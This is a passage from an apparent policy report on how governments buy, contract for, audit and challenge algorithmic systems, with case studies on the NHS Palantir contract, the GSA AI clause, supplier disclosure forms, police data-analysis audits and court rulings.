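The original procurement took more than 15 months. At that pace, NHS England would have had to start by December 2025 to choose another supplier by March 2027. If it also wanted a year to move hospitals across before the contract ended, it would have had to start by December 2024, nine months after the contract began, when many trusts had barely tried the platform.

In March 2026 newspapers reported that the government was considering leaving the contract. Palantir's Louis Mosley said this would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026). But by October two select committees had recommended that the government not extend the contract, Powell reports. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did so in its June report.

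The Health and Social Care Committee's hearing that month was mostly about timing. Coleman urged the government to announce by the summer any decision to leave, so that British companies could prepare. Bhayat said a commercial review would finish in early autumn. Gill told the committee, "We are not locked into Palantir," and cited the Homes for Ukraine exit as evidence. But she accepted that ending the contract would cause disruption.

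Rob Thompson, the NHS's chief technology officer, said that to switch suppliers the NHS would have to stop developing the platform while its replacement caught up, and would lose benefits in the meantime. He also said that officials could not fully assess the risks until they had chosen a new supplier and knew what they were buying. That may be true of the details, but it makes leaving very difficult to approve, because ministers would have to decide before they knew what leaving involved, when they already knew the cost of staying.

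In early November the Financial Times reported that the review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. Ministers were instead planning a possible British replacement in two years' time, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

James Frith, Gill's successor, announced the decision on 16 November and called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The contract will continue until March 2029, and a new tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The tender will focus on open standards and the ability of different systems to work together. The government wants more British technology, but foreign companies may bid.

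(The announcement may have come only just in time. NHS England says the first term ends in March 2027, which would put the deadline for notice in December. But its award notice gives an end date of 15 February, and 90 days before that is 17 November.)

Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in the UK. The company's opponents disagreed about whether they had won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) celebrated the end date. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, thought the decision could be a big step forward but pointed out that Palantir had gained two more years. David Nicholl of the Doctors' Association UK called it "a missed opportunity". The association also signed a joint statement that asked NHS bodies to stop using the platform or expanding their use of it, and called for an exit plan now rather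 than after the NHS has chosen a new supplier.

### Could the NHS have left in 2027?

Ten days before the announcement, Hegarty argued that the four-month problem was "nonsense". The contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support after it ends, so the NHS could have let the contract lapse in March 2027 and kept the service running while it found a replacement.

He was right that the NHS did not need a new platform within four months. It is less clear whether 24 months would have been enough. The table allows 15 to 18 months for a tender and then a year for hospitals to move. A year is probably too short, since the much smaller Homes for Ukraine system took more than a year to build and fill with data.

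| Step | If the contract had ended in March 2027 | With the extension to March 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Tender begins | December 2026 | July to December 2027 |
| NHS chooses a supplier | March to June 2028 | January to June 2029 |
| Hospitals finish moving | March to June 2029 | January to June 2030 |
| Palantir's duty to help runs out | March 2029 | March 2031 |

Hegarty's route would have worked only if a tender had come within weeks and everything had gone as fast as possible, but the government evidently thinks it needs most of a year to prepare a tender. If the route had failed, hospitals would have had no platform, or would have had to negotiate with Palantir after giving up the right to extend the contract. Ministers had good reason to avoid that risk in November 2026, but they could have avoided the dilemma if they or their predecessors had started a tender in 2025.

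The extension gives the NHS more time, but not enough for the government's own timetable. A tender that begins in October 2027 and takes 18 months will end in April 2029, a month after Palantir's contract ends. Even if the tender begins in July, only about two months will remain to move every hospital. Unless the 18 months include some of the move, the NHS will probably need the same period of support that Hegarty wanted to use in 2027. The NHS could also use one of the contract's two remaining one-year options, which would be the easiest response to a delay but would push back the end date that campaigners have just won.

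Meanwhile, NHS England has been expanding use of the platform, which would make any switch to another one a bigger job. Its October 2025 planning framework asked hospital, community and mental health providers to be using the platform's core products by 2028–29. That financial year and Palantir's contract both end in March 2029, so some trusts could finish training their staff on Foundry just as the NHS signs a contract for a different platform. Gill told MPs in June that she was willing to review the rollout plan.

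The short first term gave MPs a date to organise around, forced ministers to defend the contract in public, and led to an end date and a promise of open standards. Critics could have demanded much less under a seven-year commitment. But Palantir knew that no replacement was ready, so the NHS was in a weak position to ask for a lower price or better terms, and Stan's account of the decision mentions neither.

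Palantir may also remain the supplier after the contract ends. Frith did not say whether the company could bid in the new tender. In June 2023, before the NHS had chosen a supplier for the FDP, NHS England (2023) began a 12-month, £24.9m contract to move the products it had built during the pandemic from Foundry to the winning company's platform. Five months later it chose Palantir, so the new platform was also Foundry.

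## Model clauses and supplier disclosure forms

The contract for the NHS data platform is 586 pages long. A city that wants a chatbot can't put that much work into each purchase, and if it has no terms of its own, it will probably sign the supplier's. Several public bodies have therefore written standard terms for others to copy. These work like defaults for the buyer because they end up in the contract unless somebody objects, but the supplier has a good reason to object.

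### What the standard terms require

In 2020 Amsterdam became one of the first cities to publish contract clauses for buying algorithms. The clauses require a supplier to state the system's purpose and the choices and assumptions behind it, and to give the city enough information to explain a result to the person it affects. The supplier must also let the city or its auditors examine technical details such as the code, in confidence if these are trade secrets.

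The requirement to explain choices could have helped the benefits fraud unit in the earlier example, whose rule flagged hostel residents because engineers had linked claimants by address. An auditor who read the code would have found the link but not the reason for it. If the supplier had had to explain in writing why it chose addresses over tenancies, someone at the unit might have noticed the problem with hostels. But the clause would not have helped if the unit's own analysts had made the choice.

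The European Union's model clauses grew out of Amsterdam's. A network of public buyers, supported by the European Commission, published the current version in March 2025. It has a full set of clauses for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter set for the rest. Under the full set, the supplier promises the buyer much of what the Act requires, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The clauses leave out payment, liability and intellectual property, so a city has to attach them to a contract that covers those subjects.

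*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, sets out what US federal agencies' contracts must achieve but mostly leaves the wording to the agencies. Contracts must bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. They must also protect against lock-in, for example with terms on moving data and models elsewhere. The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written its own clause for language models.

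American cities and states formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 600 public organisations as members. It publishes a vendor agreement, which is a template of contract terms, and an AI FactSheet, a form on which suppliers describe their products.

| Terms | Data and portability | Explanation and testing | Changes to the system | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU clauses, 2025 | The buyer keeps rights in its own data and can have datasets handed over | Documentation, explanations of individual results, audits | New documentation after a substantial change | The supplier, if the contract includes the clauses |
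| Budget office memo, 2025 | Limits on training with agency data; terms on moving data and models | Regular monitoring by the agency | Notice of new AI features | Federal agencies, through their contracts |
| GSA clause, 2026 | Deletion of government data and custom models when the contract ends | Government tests of the live system; a record of an AI agent's steps | Notice of harmful changes; time to try a replacement model | The supplier, in contracts for language models |
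| GovAI FactSheet | Questions about training data | Questions about test results and outside evaluations | A question about updates | Nobody, unless the buyer makes it a condition |

The buyer has to enforce all of these, because a hostel resident or a hospital patient is not a party to the contract and generally can't make a supplier keep a promise in it.

### How the federal clause changed

GSA published two drafts in 2026 before its clause took effect on 19 October. It issued the final version as a "class deviation", which changes an agency's buying rules immediately and leaves formal rulemaking for later. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that GSA planned to add the clause in November to the main schedule of long-term contracts that agencies use to buy commercial products. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

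The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for any kind of AI. The June draft and the final clause cover only large language models. The March draft would have covered a police agency's face-matching software that uses a threshold chosen by the supplier, but the final clause does not.

GSA also gave up some of the rights it had sought. In March it proposed a licence to use a supplier's system for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the wording Anthropic refused from the Pentagon. By June it had limited the licence to the work described in the contract, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The June draft would still have required 30 days' notice before any planned material change to a model. The final clause requires the supplier to report a change within seven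 days, and only if it makes the model less accurate or truthful, more biased or less well guarded.

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the problem. Suppose a supplier updates its model on 1 March and realises on 20 March that the new version gives worse answers about disability benefits. Under the June draft, the agency would have known by the end of January that a change was coming. Under the final clause, it may not hear until 27 March, by which time its staff will have relied on the worse answers for nearly four weeks. The final clause does have the advantage of covering damage that nobody foresaw when planning the update.

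The government did well in other respects. The June draft let it suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with the problem, but Will reports that it can now suspend one at any time. The clause also overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's own agreements, including those that a user accepts by clicking "I agree".

### Suppliers' objections

Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Other suppliers objected mainly to the cost and to being responsible for work they did not control. BSA, a trade body for software companies, argued that firms offering a service built on someone else's language model would probably be unable to comply, and should be exempt unless they built custom systems for the government. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the rule and reduce the paperwork. It also said that passing the obligations on to developers of open-weight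 models was unworkable.

That last complaint was strong because a company that downloads a free model may have no contract with its developer, and so no way to make the developer promise anything. Nvidia proposed that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. Under the final clause, a contractor passes the terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The terms would presumably not bind a developer that published its weights and never sees an agency's files.

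GSA also made concessions on trade secrets. The June draft excluded them from the documents a supplier had to provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But the final clause also lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. Without that right, the exclusion would be a serious gap. Testing can't show why a model leans one way, but an agency often only needs to know whether it does. The housing department in the earlier example could run its own prompt pairs on rent caps without learning how the supplier trained the model.

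For AI agents, the clause requires a record of the steps the system took, the sources it retrieved and which human reviewers had access, as far as the system records them. The clause describes this record as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This limit is sensible because an investigator could still learn from the record that an agent never opened a claimant's tenancy agreement, which is more useful than a plausible explanation of why it flagged the claimant as suspicious.

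### Thirty days to test a replacement

The GSA clause requires a supplier to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions of a model side by side before the old one is replaced or withdrawn. The period is at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. This is one of the most practical terms in the templates, because an update can change thousands of answers even if the agency hasn't chosen a new product.

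Testing a replacement model in that time takes a lot of work. Suppose a benefits office has an assistant that gets 2% of answers wrong, and it wants to know whether the replacement gets 4% wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, it needs to put about 1,100 questions to each model. If a caseworker takes ten minutes to mark an answer, marking the new model's answers will take more than 180 hours, or nearly five weeks for one person. The office would need two people to finish within 30 days and three to finish within 15, assuming it had already marked the old model's answers.

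Another AI model could do much of the marking, although someone would have to check that it marked correctly. An office that started the evaluation window without test questions would probably not have time to write a good set.

Lyu and colleagues cite a survey in which 95% of British councils were using or exploring generative AI. They also cite other research that found most councils managed AI through their ordinary project procedures, with no dedicated ethical framework. A council without such a framework could copy every clause in the GSA document and never use the right to test.

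The right is also weaker if the agency buys through a reseller. When another company decides to retire the underlying model, the reseller only has to tell the agency within five business days and do its best to provide the replacement. Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one version of its Claude Sonnet model on 30 November. A reseller that used all five days would have told its customers on 7 October, leaving them 54 days, which is enough for a 30-day test. If a developer gave only three weeks' notice, the agency would have too little time for the test even if the reseller met its contract terms.

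### What suppliers write when a city asks

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a product's purpose, training data, accuracy and oversight. Suppliers generally have to fill one in to join the coalition or sell to its members, and the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert et al., 2026) is among the first studies of suppliers' answers.

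The researchers collected all 39 forms that suppliers had submitted to the coalition by October 2025, including some that were not public. Two researchers independently scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, giving one point for little or no relevant information, two for partial information and three for substantive information. The researchers settled disagreements by discussion, looked for recurring patterns in the wording, and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

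Suppliers were best at describing their products' intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms got full marks. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 got the middle one and 7 got full marks. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. A chatbot supplier that got the middle score named "publicly available government webpages" as its source but did not identify the governments.

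Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of them listed a measure, such as word error rate. None of the suppliers that did report results had tested their products on a public dataset, so a city could not repeat the tests or compare two products. When the form asked about responsible AI policies, many suppliers left the box blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was "in progress".

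Even when a supplier gives a number, a city may learn very little from it. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". Suppose a city receives 1,000 housing applications, 100 of them from people about to lose their homes. A program that marked every application as non-urgent would be right 90% of the time and miss all 100. To interpret the figure, the city needs to know which cases the supplier tested and how it counted mistakes.

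Suppliers had several reasons to be vague. Some treated the form as an advertisement, which is natural when it appears in a public list of products. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it, but also worried that competitors could use freedom-of-information law to get anything it wrote to an agency. Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Others didn't know the answers; for example, a company that builds a permit assistant on GPT-4 can't describe data that OpenAI has never shown it.

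The officials wanted different things from the form. A finance specialist in a small city did not care how a product was programmed, only whether it solved the problem. An AI programme manager always thought about training data, because of the risks to women and people of colour. Officials who could not judge the technical answers often relied on general security certificates, which don't cover whether a model is biased or suits the job. The coalition gave them little help, since its reviewers mainly checked that the forms were complete.

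Some officials still found the form useful for starting a conversation. One privacy specialist described a supplier that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the form to trap it. When another supplier writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the software. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the form but not certifying products based on it. They suggest combining it with pilots, independent audits and the agency's own tests.

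The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true or the products were good. The researchers chose which questions to match with each part of the rubric, and others might have matched them differently. All the suppliers had joined a scheme meant to encourage openness, so those outside it may well disclose less. But a supplier might write more for a city about to sign a contract than for a public website.

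A buyer could ask for both a short public form and a confidential technical annex, much as Amsterdam lets auditors see trade secrets. This would reassure suppliers worried about competitors only if public-records law protected the annex from disclosure. Suppliers that lack the information themselves would still be unable to provide it.

### Terms that protect the data but not the design

Most of the American terms are strongest on data, which is understandable because an agency that loses control of people's records could do serious harm and break the law. Such terms would protect the hostel residents' privacy quite well. But the software would still flag the residents even if the fraud unit owned every record, stopped its supplier from training on them and got them all back when the contract ended.

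The GSA clause covers more than raw data. At the end of a contract, the supplier must delete government data and anything custom-made from it, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and document the deletion. (The system uses embeddings and indexes to search an agency's documents.) This stops the supplier from keeping what it learned in those forms, but it could also destroy work the agency still needs. An agency that has spent a year adapting a model to its case files and wants to preserve that work must ask the supplier in writing to keep or transfer it. The NHS platform's contract is more generous, because the NHS keeps a permanent licence to the code written for it.

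GSA seems to have considered a broader approach. A law firm's summary on LexBlog lists terms in the March draft on data portability, interoperability and barriers to alternative suppliers. Such terms can help an agency switch products, but the agency will carry the same assumptions over if nobody has written them down. Of the templates compared here, Amsterdam's and the EU's are the most useful for recording those assumptions, because they require the supplier to document how it designed the system as well as what it did with the data.

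### Do buyers use and enforce the terms?

No public body appears to publish how many contracts contain the Amsterdam clauses, the EU clauses or the GovAI vendor agreement. The FactSheet figures show why a count would be useful. Hundreds of suppliers and more than 300 public organisations use the form, according to a figure cited by Kuehnert and colleagues, but the coalition had received only 39 completed forms by October 2025. Suppliers may have sent many others directly to cities, where outsiders can't easily find them.

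There also seems to be no published case of a public body using any of these terms to withhold payment from an AI supplier or end its contract. The GSA clause is too new for the lack of cases to mean much. The older templates have had more time to produce one, but buyers and suppliers tend to settle disputes privately, and a supplier that fixes a problem after a written warning leaves no public record. The terms may therefore work better than the lack of cases suggests, or it may be that nobody checks whether suppliers comply.

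Bargaining power probably explains part of it. GSA negotiates for one of the largest customers in the world, yet many of the obligations it got require only "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts". A supplier that provides a replacement model a week late can argue that it made such efforts. A city with two possible suppliers for its planning software has far less leverage. The coalition's 600 members could do better together, for instance by refusing any FactSheet without a test result.

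Ending a contract is also expensive for the buyer, even when the supplier is at fault. If an agency terminates an order because the supplier broke the terms, the GSA clause caps the supplier's share of the system's shutdown costs at 25% of the order's value. Suppose the order is worth $400,000 and the shutdown costs $300,000. The supplier would pay at most $100,000 and the agency would pay the rest, at least $200,000, so a manager might reasonably tolerate a few late notices rather than terminate.

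## Audits and court challenges

A public body can enforce a contract term only if it knows the supplier has broken it, and a harmful default may not break any term. Auditors can uncover both breaches and harmful defaults, but only within the scope of their audit.

### What each kind of audit can find

Suppose auditors visit the benefits fraud unit from the earlier example, whose rule flagged 100 hostel residents because engineers had linked claimants by address.

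In a source-code review, specialists read the supplier's program. They might find a hidden route that lets an outsider log in or copy records, and if they read everything carefully they can largely rule one out. But they would probably miss the problem with the hostels, because the link between claimants and addresses belongs to the data model that engineers built for the unit, not to the supplier's general program. Even if the reviewers found the threshold of three claimants, they would see only that the software applied it correctly, since the code would not show who lived at those addresses.

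A tester who compared outcomes across groups would quickly notice the disparity for hostel residents, who make up 10% of claimants but 100% of those flagged. The tester would first have to find out which addresses were hostels, because the unit never recorded building types. Outcome tests also can't detect a back door that nobody has used yet.

A reviewer could use the logs to catch an investigator looking up a neighbour, or to see that an engineer lowered the threshold from four to three one afternoon in May. The reviewer would learn nothing from them about a default that had not changed since the system launched. Such a review also requires a log, and the Metropolitan Police began its conduct pilot before it had one.

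Auditors can also examine the agency instead of the software, by reading its contracts and risk assessments and interviewing its staff. They might find that nobody at the fraud unit can explain why the rule used addresses. That would be a good reason to look further, but it wouldn't show whether the rule was unfair.

### Bavaria's code review

In 2022 the Bavarian police bought Gotham, Palantir's product for police and intelligence agencies, for about €5m a year over five years. They call their version VeRA. Two Green members of the state parliament asked how the government would make sure it contained no back door. In its answers, published in *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem* (Adjei and Schulze, 2022), the interior ministry said an independent institute would check all the source code for malware and hidden access routes. The job went to the Fraunhofer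 Institute for Secure Information Technology.

The police started testing VeRA in mid-November 2022 without any real data. They added real data in March 2023, after the review had ended, the ministry later told the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament. The government announced that the institute had found no back doors, and the detectives' union, the BDK, called the review a success. The review therefore helped determine when the police could load real records, but there is no sign that it changed the software or the contract.

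Bavaria has kept the institute's report secret. A state can reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell how the reviewers tested the installed copy, which might differ from the code they read. A published summary of the methods would have revealed much less than the full report.

The result also applies only to the version the institute examined. Bavaria's contract lets the state check the code again at regular intervals, but the ministry did not promise a full review after each update. If Palantir updated the software monthly and the state reviewed it once a year, 11 of every 12 versions would run unchecked. Members of the state parliament in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg, which planned to use the same system, asked how their government would stop the first update from leaking data.

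The ministry also told Adjei and Schulze that police analysts alone set the rules for merging data in VeRA, and that the system logs every merge. That should ease worries about Palantir's influence on the data model. But the rules partly determine whose names appear when an officer searches for a suspect, and a check for back doors would not have assessed them.

It also could not show how the police would use the system. Finding that out required records of its use. Politicians had justified the software by the need to prevent serious threats such as terrorist attacks, but heise online's *Palantir: German investigators also use big data for minor crimes* reports that the Bavarian police used VeRA almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, including for property crimes.

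### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending and performance, examined government agencies as well as their software. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) assessed each system against a framework covering governance, data and models, privacy, and IT controls. The court chose the systems partly for their effect on the public, so they are not a random sample.

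Three of the nine algorithms audited met all the basic requirements. They matched traffic fines to addresses, helped decide whether people were medically fit to drive, and checked benefit payments. The other six each failed at least one requirement. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

Two of the agencies that failed had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, used software that assessed the quality of passport photographs. *Algoritmes getoetst*, the court's full report in Dutch, explains that the software had become a "black box" to the office because its contract with the supplier included no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office could not check whether the software still worked properly. It might never have known if the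 software rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often, though the auditors did not establish that this was happening.

They recommended that agencies buying or outsourcing algorithms write down the terms of use and keep checking that suppliers comply. That would change the contract, but it would change the software only if the agencies found a fault.

The police failed the audit over their Crime Anticipation System, which forecast where and when crime was likely. They had not checked the system for bias. The justice minister objected in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, that the auditors had applied general privacy law instead of the law on police data. She said nobody could predict how the police would have scored under the correct law. Her objection did not address the criticism about bias.

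By February 2026 the police had quietly dropped the system. Her successor as justice minister, David van Weel, explained in *Vragen van het lid El Abassi* (El Abassi and Van Weel, 2026) that it no longer met current standards and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth. He credited the police's own tighter checks on AI, which had begun about 18 months earlier, and did not mention the audit. The auditors may have helped prompt those checks, but the police still took nearly four years to drop the software. The police had also built this system themselves, so they had no supplier to negotiate with.

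### Public registers and their gaps

An auditor has to know that a system exists before examining it. For a follow-up report, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 Dutch public bodies what AI they had. They reported 433 systems, of which only 5% (about 22) were in the government's public register. They had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems. The court warned that agencies had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. Many of the systems were still experiments, which makes these gaps somewhat less alarming.

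The United Kingdom has a similar register, based on its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Public bodies use this template to describe an algorithm's purpose, supplier, data, risks and human oversight. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but no statute requires its use, and councils and police forces can choose whether to take part. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the government had published only 33 records by January 2025.

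The collection has grown since then, but even an up-to-date count would not show how many systems are missing, because there is no complete public list for comparison. Each record also contains the agency's description of a system, not a test of it. If the Dutch passport office had filled in the British form, it could not have explained how its photo software worked. A register on its own doesn't change the software, the law or the contract, but a journalist or auditor can use it as a starting point.

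### Illinois finds federal users in its camera data

In June 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced an audit of Flock Safety's number-plate cameras. Capitol News Illinois reported that the audit followed an allegation that police from another state had used Flock to look for a woman who had recently had an abortion. In 2023 Illinois had banned using such data to investigate out-of-state abortions or people's immigration status, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025).

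Giannoulias's staff examined data sharing at 12 local police agencies and found in August that Customs and Border Protection had access to Illinois cameras. In a statement quoted in Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025), his office said that Flock lacked proper safeguards and that its leaders had not known about the company's own pilot with the border agency. If so, Flock's leaders could have unknowingly given a wrong answer to a buyer who asked about federal access.

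Hundreds of Illinois police departments use Flock, so a sample of 12 departments is small. It was enough to reveal a problem caused by the supplier's arrangements, because such a problem is likely to affect many customers. A sample this small is much less likely to reveal misuse by individual departments. If one department in 50 were breaking the law, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 78% of the time.

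Giannoulias ordered Flock to cut off the border agency. Flock paused its federal pilots across the country and then changed its sharing settings, so the audit changed the product without any new law. Markoff, Tressel and Jones (2025) reported in *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out* that Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts with Flock.

A week later, the auditors found that police in the village of Forest Park had given the border agency access through a system from another supplier, Motorola Solutions. Motorola helped the village turn off federal sharing, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias audit uncovers Forest Park Police Department sharing license plate reader data*. A town that had switched from Flock to Motorola could have run into the same problem.

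### When the buyer can only adjust the results

An agency that finds unfair results may not be able to change the software that produced them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what a college can do in that position. Many colleges buy early-warning systems that predict which new students will not finish their courses, and advisers contact the students they flag. Struggling students whom the system misses don't get a call. When it flags someone who would have done well, it wastes an appointment and may make the student feel unwelcome.

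Suppliers generally don't let a college inspect or retrain the model, but the college can adjust the predictions afterwards. The researchers tested six ways to do this with data from a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the college's live system, so they built a replica of the same general type. They used half of the college's 168,550 records of first-semester students to train the replica, a quarter to set up the corrections and the remaining 42,138 for the final test. Once the replica was trained, they treated it as a model they could not inspect or retrain.

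First they calibrated the scores, so that about 70% of students with a predicted 70% chance of finishing really did finish. Even this step raised the share of struggling students the system missed, from 37% to 44% among domestic students and from 41% to 56% among international students.

The researchers then applied each correction separately for age, gender and residency. The table shows how many of the 42,138 predictions changed, with the three attributes ordered from least to most affected.

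| Correction | Predictions changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| GetFair: one new cut-off for all students | 942 to 1,189 | Flagged slightly fewer students and missed more who were struggling |
| Decoupled classifiers: a separate adjustment for each group | 0 to 23 | Almost no change |
| Reject option: changes borderline predictions according to group | 1,141 to 1,693 | Widened the gap in flag rates between domestic and international students from 16 to 21 points |
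| Modification with bias scores: reverses predictions that seem biased | 0 to 4,842 | Nearly closed one gender gap but missed far more struggling students |
| Bias mitigation: uses a second model to correct one group | 0 to 706 | Widened the same residency gap from 16 to 20 points |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction: aims to flag half of each group | 14,326 to 15,485 | Flagged about half of all students |

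The bias-score method shows that a correction can improve a fairness measure and still do harm. At first, the system wrongly flagged 3.4% of the women who went on to finish and 6.9% of the men. The correction cut those rates to 0.2% and 0.5%, nearly closing the gap, mostly by flagging fewer people. The system then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the measured gap shrinks while students are no better served.

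Two of the methods moved the residency gap the wrong way because the researchers' versions assumed that the smallest group was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students whom it missed from 56% to 77%. (Whether a prediction of success is an advantage is debatable, since a flag brings help as well as stigma.)

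The researchers then reran both methods, treating the group with the lowest predicted success as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation changed nothing. The reject option narrowed the residency gap to under 9 points but missed half of struggling domestic students, up from 44%.

The last method in the table came closest to equal flag rates, but it flagged about half the students. A college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser about 100 students in the first weeks of term, and the list would not help much in deciding whom to call first.

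Part of the difficulty is mathematical. If 80% of one group of students and 60% of another will finish college, a system that predicted perfectly would flag 20% of the first group and 40% of the second as not finishing. It could flag equal shares of both groups only by making mistakes. A college that builds its own model faces the same limit.

The study therefore shows that these corrections work badly, but not how much the supplier's control contributes to the problem. The researchers did not test what a college with full access to the model could have achieved, and even a college that owned its model could have assumed that the smallest group was disadvantaged. The results come from one college and a replica that may not match the real system's predictions, and the data counts students who transferred elsewhere as failures.

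The corrections altered the results but not the model or the contract. McConvey and colleagues recommend that contracts state how the supplier trained the model and give the college a right to retrain it. They also cite research suggesting that expanding the capacity to help people can do more good than improving predictions, so a college might gain more from hiring another adviser.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

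People harmed by a system can sometimes go to court without waiting for the agency to act. Houston's school district rated teachers partly on scores from EVAAS, a program that estimates how much a teacher has improved pupils' test results. A poor score could contribute to a teacher's dismissal. SAS, the software company that makes EVAAS, treated the code as a trade secret and did not share it even with the district.

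In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but allowed them to go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them a fair process. A typing error or a bug could give a teacher the wrong score, and the teachers had no meaningful way to check. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score could change the scores of others.

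The judge did not order SAS to reveal its code. If a secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. The case changed the district's policy but not the software or any statute, and SAS could keep selling the same product to other districts.

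Eric Loomis had failed with a similar complaint the year before, when the Wisconsin court thought the secret score had made no difference to his sentence. That was harder to argue in Houston, where the district had used the scores to help justify dismissals.

### Germany's ruling on police data analysis

On 16 February 2023, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in two states, Hesse and Hamburg, that allowed police to analyse data automatically. It declared Hamburg's law void and Hesse's incompatible with the constitution (Bäuerle 2026, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*). Hesse was already running Gotham under the name HessenData, and the court let the police keep using it for a limited time, under conditions, while the state rewrote its law.

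The court held that the police can use automated analysis, but that they need stronger grounds the more intrusive it is. Lawmakers can make it less intrusive by limiting the data and the methods. A search that links only the convictions of known burglars could therefore need weaker grounds than one that also includes victims, witnesses and everyone whose phone was near the scene. The Bavarian code review did not address these decisions about what to put in the data model and how to link it.

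Hesse amended its law and kept using HessenData, according to heise online's *Missing link*. Officers there run several thousand queries a year. The ruling changed the conditions for using the software, but Hesse kept its supplier. Bäuerle describes a wave of legislation that followed, as other states and the federal government wrote similar powers into law. The ruling, which struck down two laws, helped prompt these new ones, which had to take account of the court's limits.

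Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why lawmakers made so little use of the court's advice in the new laws, especially on choosing which data to include. Jonas Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, objects to the permanent pool in which the police combine data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders before an officer runs any search. He argues that the pool alone makes the laws unconstitutional, because they don't limit who goes into it or for how long.

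The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil-rights organisation, has taken the new laws in Hesse and Bavaria back to the Constitutional Court. It filed the Bavarian complaint in July 2025, according to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*. In March 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, sent the court its assessment of the Hessian law. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs* (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026) covers whether anyone can audit the analysis and whether the state could avoid depending on its supplier. Both complaints were still pending in September.

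The federal government's 2026 draft laws would also allow the police to use products such as Gotham. GFF (2026) complains that the drafts contain no rules to protect police data from errors, leaks or manipulation and would let the police give data to private companies for training AI.

Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that ministers, who have to answer to parliament for what the police do, can't do so properly if nobody in government knows how the software works. Better privacy rules would not solve this problem. A Bavarian minister who had read the whole code review could tell parliament that the institute had found no back door, but might still be unable to explain why a witness to one burglary had turned up in the search results for another.

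## Open standards and state-owned data models

An auditor can only examine a design after someone has chosen it, but a government can make some of the choices beforehand by requiring an *open standard*, a published format or specification that any supplier may implement and no supplier controls. Ministers have said that the next NHS tender will focus on open standards. The effect could be large or small, because a product can be open in only some respects.

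### Formats, interfaces and meaning

The table applies three levels of openness to the benefits fraud unit from the earlier example, whose rule flagged hostel residents because they shared an address.

| Level | What a standard settles | In the fraud unit | What the supplier can still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | How a program stores a document or table | Any spreadsheet program can open the list of claimants | What each column means |
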